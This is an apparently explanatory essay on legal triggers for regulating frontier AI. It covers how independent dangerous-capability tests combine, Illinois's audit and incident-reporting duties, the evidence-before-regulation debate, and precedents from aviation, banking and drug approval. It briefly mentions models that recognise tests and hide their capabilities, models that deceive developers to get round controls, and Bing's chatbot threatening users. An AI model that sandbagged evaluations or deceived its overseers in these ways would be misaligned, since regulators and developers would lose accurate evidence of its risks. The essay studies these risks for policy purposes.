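Now suppose a second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the first test wrongly flags a harmless model, the second is no more likely to flag that model than any other harmless one. Likewise, if the first misses a dangerous model, the second is no more likely to miss that model than any other dangerous one. The legislature can require a response only when both tests flag a model, or whenever at least one does.

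| Trigger | Dangerous models caught, out of 50 | Harmless models flagged, out of 950 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests | 32 | About 10 | 77% |
| Either test | 48 | About 181 | 21% |

Requiring two positive results before flagging a model makes a flag much more reliable, but misses 18 dangerous models instead of 10. Flagging a model after either positive result misses only two, but raises many more false alarms. A legislature can combine these rules by requiring a less burdensome response, such as further testing and restricted access, after the first positive result and a more burdensome one, such as blocking the release, after the second.

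All this depends on the two tests being independent. If the second test repeats the first one's questions, it will flag the same 135 models and the probability will stay at 30%. Suppose the second test copies the first one's result half the time and is independent otherwise. It then flags 90% of the dangerous models that the first test flagged and 55% of the harmless ones, so the probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous rises only to about 41%. Tests run by different companies are not independent if they use the same set of questions. An interview with a biologist and a laboratory trial are more likely to fail for different reasons. Even very different tests can still share a weakness if the model recognises both as tests and hides what it can do.

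The right trigger also changes as models improve. If half of new models had the dangerous capability, a single positive result would mean an 89% chance that a model had it. A rule that still required two positive results would be too lenient, even if the tests had not changed.

### Duties to report and to admit auditors

A trigger works only if the evidence reaches the person who has to apply it. Laws can require developers to report incidents or to let outsiders check their work. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but Illinois will require them every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

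Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state agency will report each year from 2029 on incidents and recommend any updates to the Act. The Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. An auditor can see a developer's unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security.

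The audit mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own rules. Each company sets its own capability thresholds and the criteria for revising them. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as long as it explained why. Companies can be fined for breaking a promise but not for rewriting it first, which gives them a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and $3 million for later ones.

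Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers incidents that kill or injure someone and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it might not have counted unless investigators found such deception. Such near misses may be the most useful evidence a regulator can get, because they come before a disaster. Illinois may learn of some from large developers, which must send it summaries, normally every three months, of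 any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will want the work again next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and changed the system for a random half. A central fund paid those plants' auditors, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois could adopt random assignment and a central fund even though a judgement about an AI model is harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

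### How much evidence to require before acting

Some people think legislators should wait for much better evidence before they restrict AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

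The best argument for waiting is again that inertia makes a mistaken rule hard to reverse.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Companies also hold much of the evidence and may not share it, so legislators who wait for proof before they require disclosure may never get that proof. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong.

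Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. When evidence is weak, policymakers may have reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they have reason to adopt a process rule because it will produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

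Their argument is strongest on reporting duties. They go too far when they call the downside of registering models practically negligible, since a badly written duty can overwhelm a small agency with useless reports. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and point out that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they do not refute them.

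The two sides are closer than they appear. *A Path* set its high bar only for highly committal policies. It also called for model registration and incident reporting, but did not specify what regulators should do. In a 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

A calculation shows why no single standard of evidence suits every rule. A rule is worth its cost if:

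> probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the risk the rule removes > cost of the rule

Suppose a catastrophe would cost €100 billion. A reporting duty costs €10 million and removes 1% of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A power to block releases costs €10 billion and removes half the risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 20%. An official who puts the probability at 5% should support the reporting duty and oppose the power to block. If the reports later raise her estimate to 24%, she should support both. People may still disagree about whether the reports will arrive in time, and anyone who expects the first clear evidence to be a catastrophe will want the power to block at a lower probability.

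### Triggers in aviation, banking and medicine

Other industries have used rules of this kind for decades. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have a more mixed record than the AI developer Russell Twilligear suggests. In TechTarget, he claims that these regulators would be "insanely aggressive" if experts reported risks as high as those they see in AI.

Aviation has the best results. In the late 1990s, US officials and airlines set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident and incident data and agree on changes. The team reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though without a control group, nobody can say how much of that came from better aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration, which had helped set up the team, estimated that without a fix,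 the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Despite this clear warning, it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Banking law has a stricter trigger. Since 1991, US regulators have had to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below fixed levels. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2011, after hundreds of banks had failed, and found that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital is a lagging indicator, so a bank has often been in trouble for a while by the time its capital falls below the threshold. An AI rule triggered by deaths or a billion dollars of damage also relies on a lagging indicator.

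Medicine has the most detailed record. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some drugs onto the market on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the manufacturer runs a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases. The FDA had withdrawn 10 approvals and not yet decided on 7. It had made the other 29 permanent, so at least 9 of those lacked such evidence.

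Even a clear failure did not always lead to quick action. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the result and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and sped up the process for withdrawing drugs.

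Permission to release a frontier model could likewise expire on a fixed date unless independent tests had confirmed the developer's safety claims. A developer that disputed the results would then lose money by delaying, whereas Makena's manufacturer could keep selling its drug while the dispute continued.
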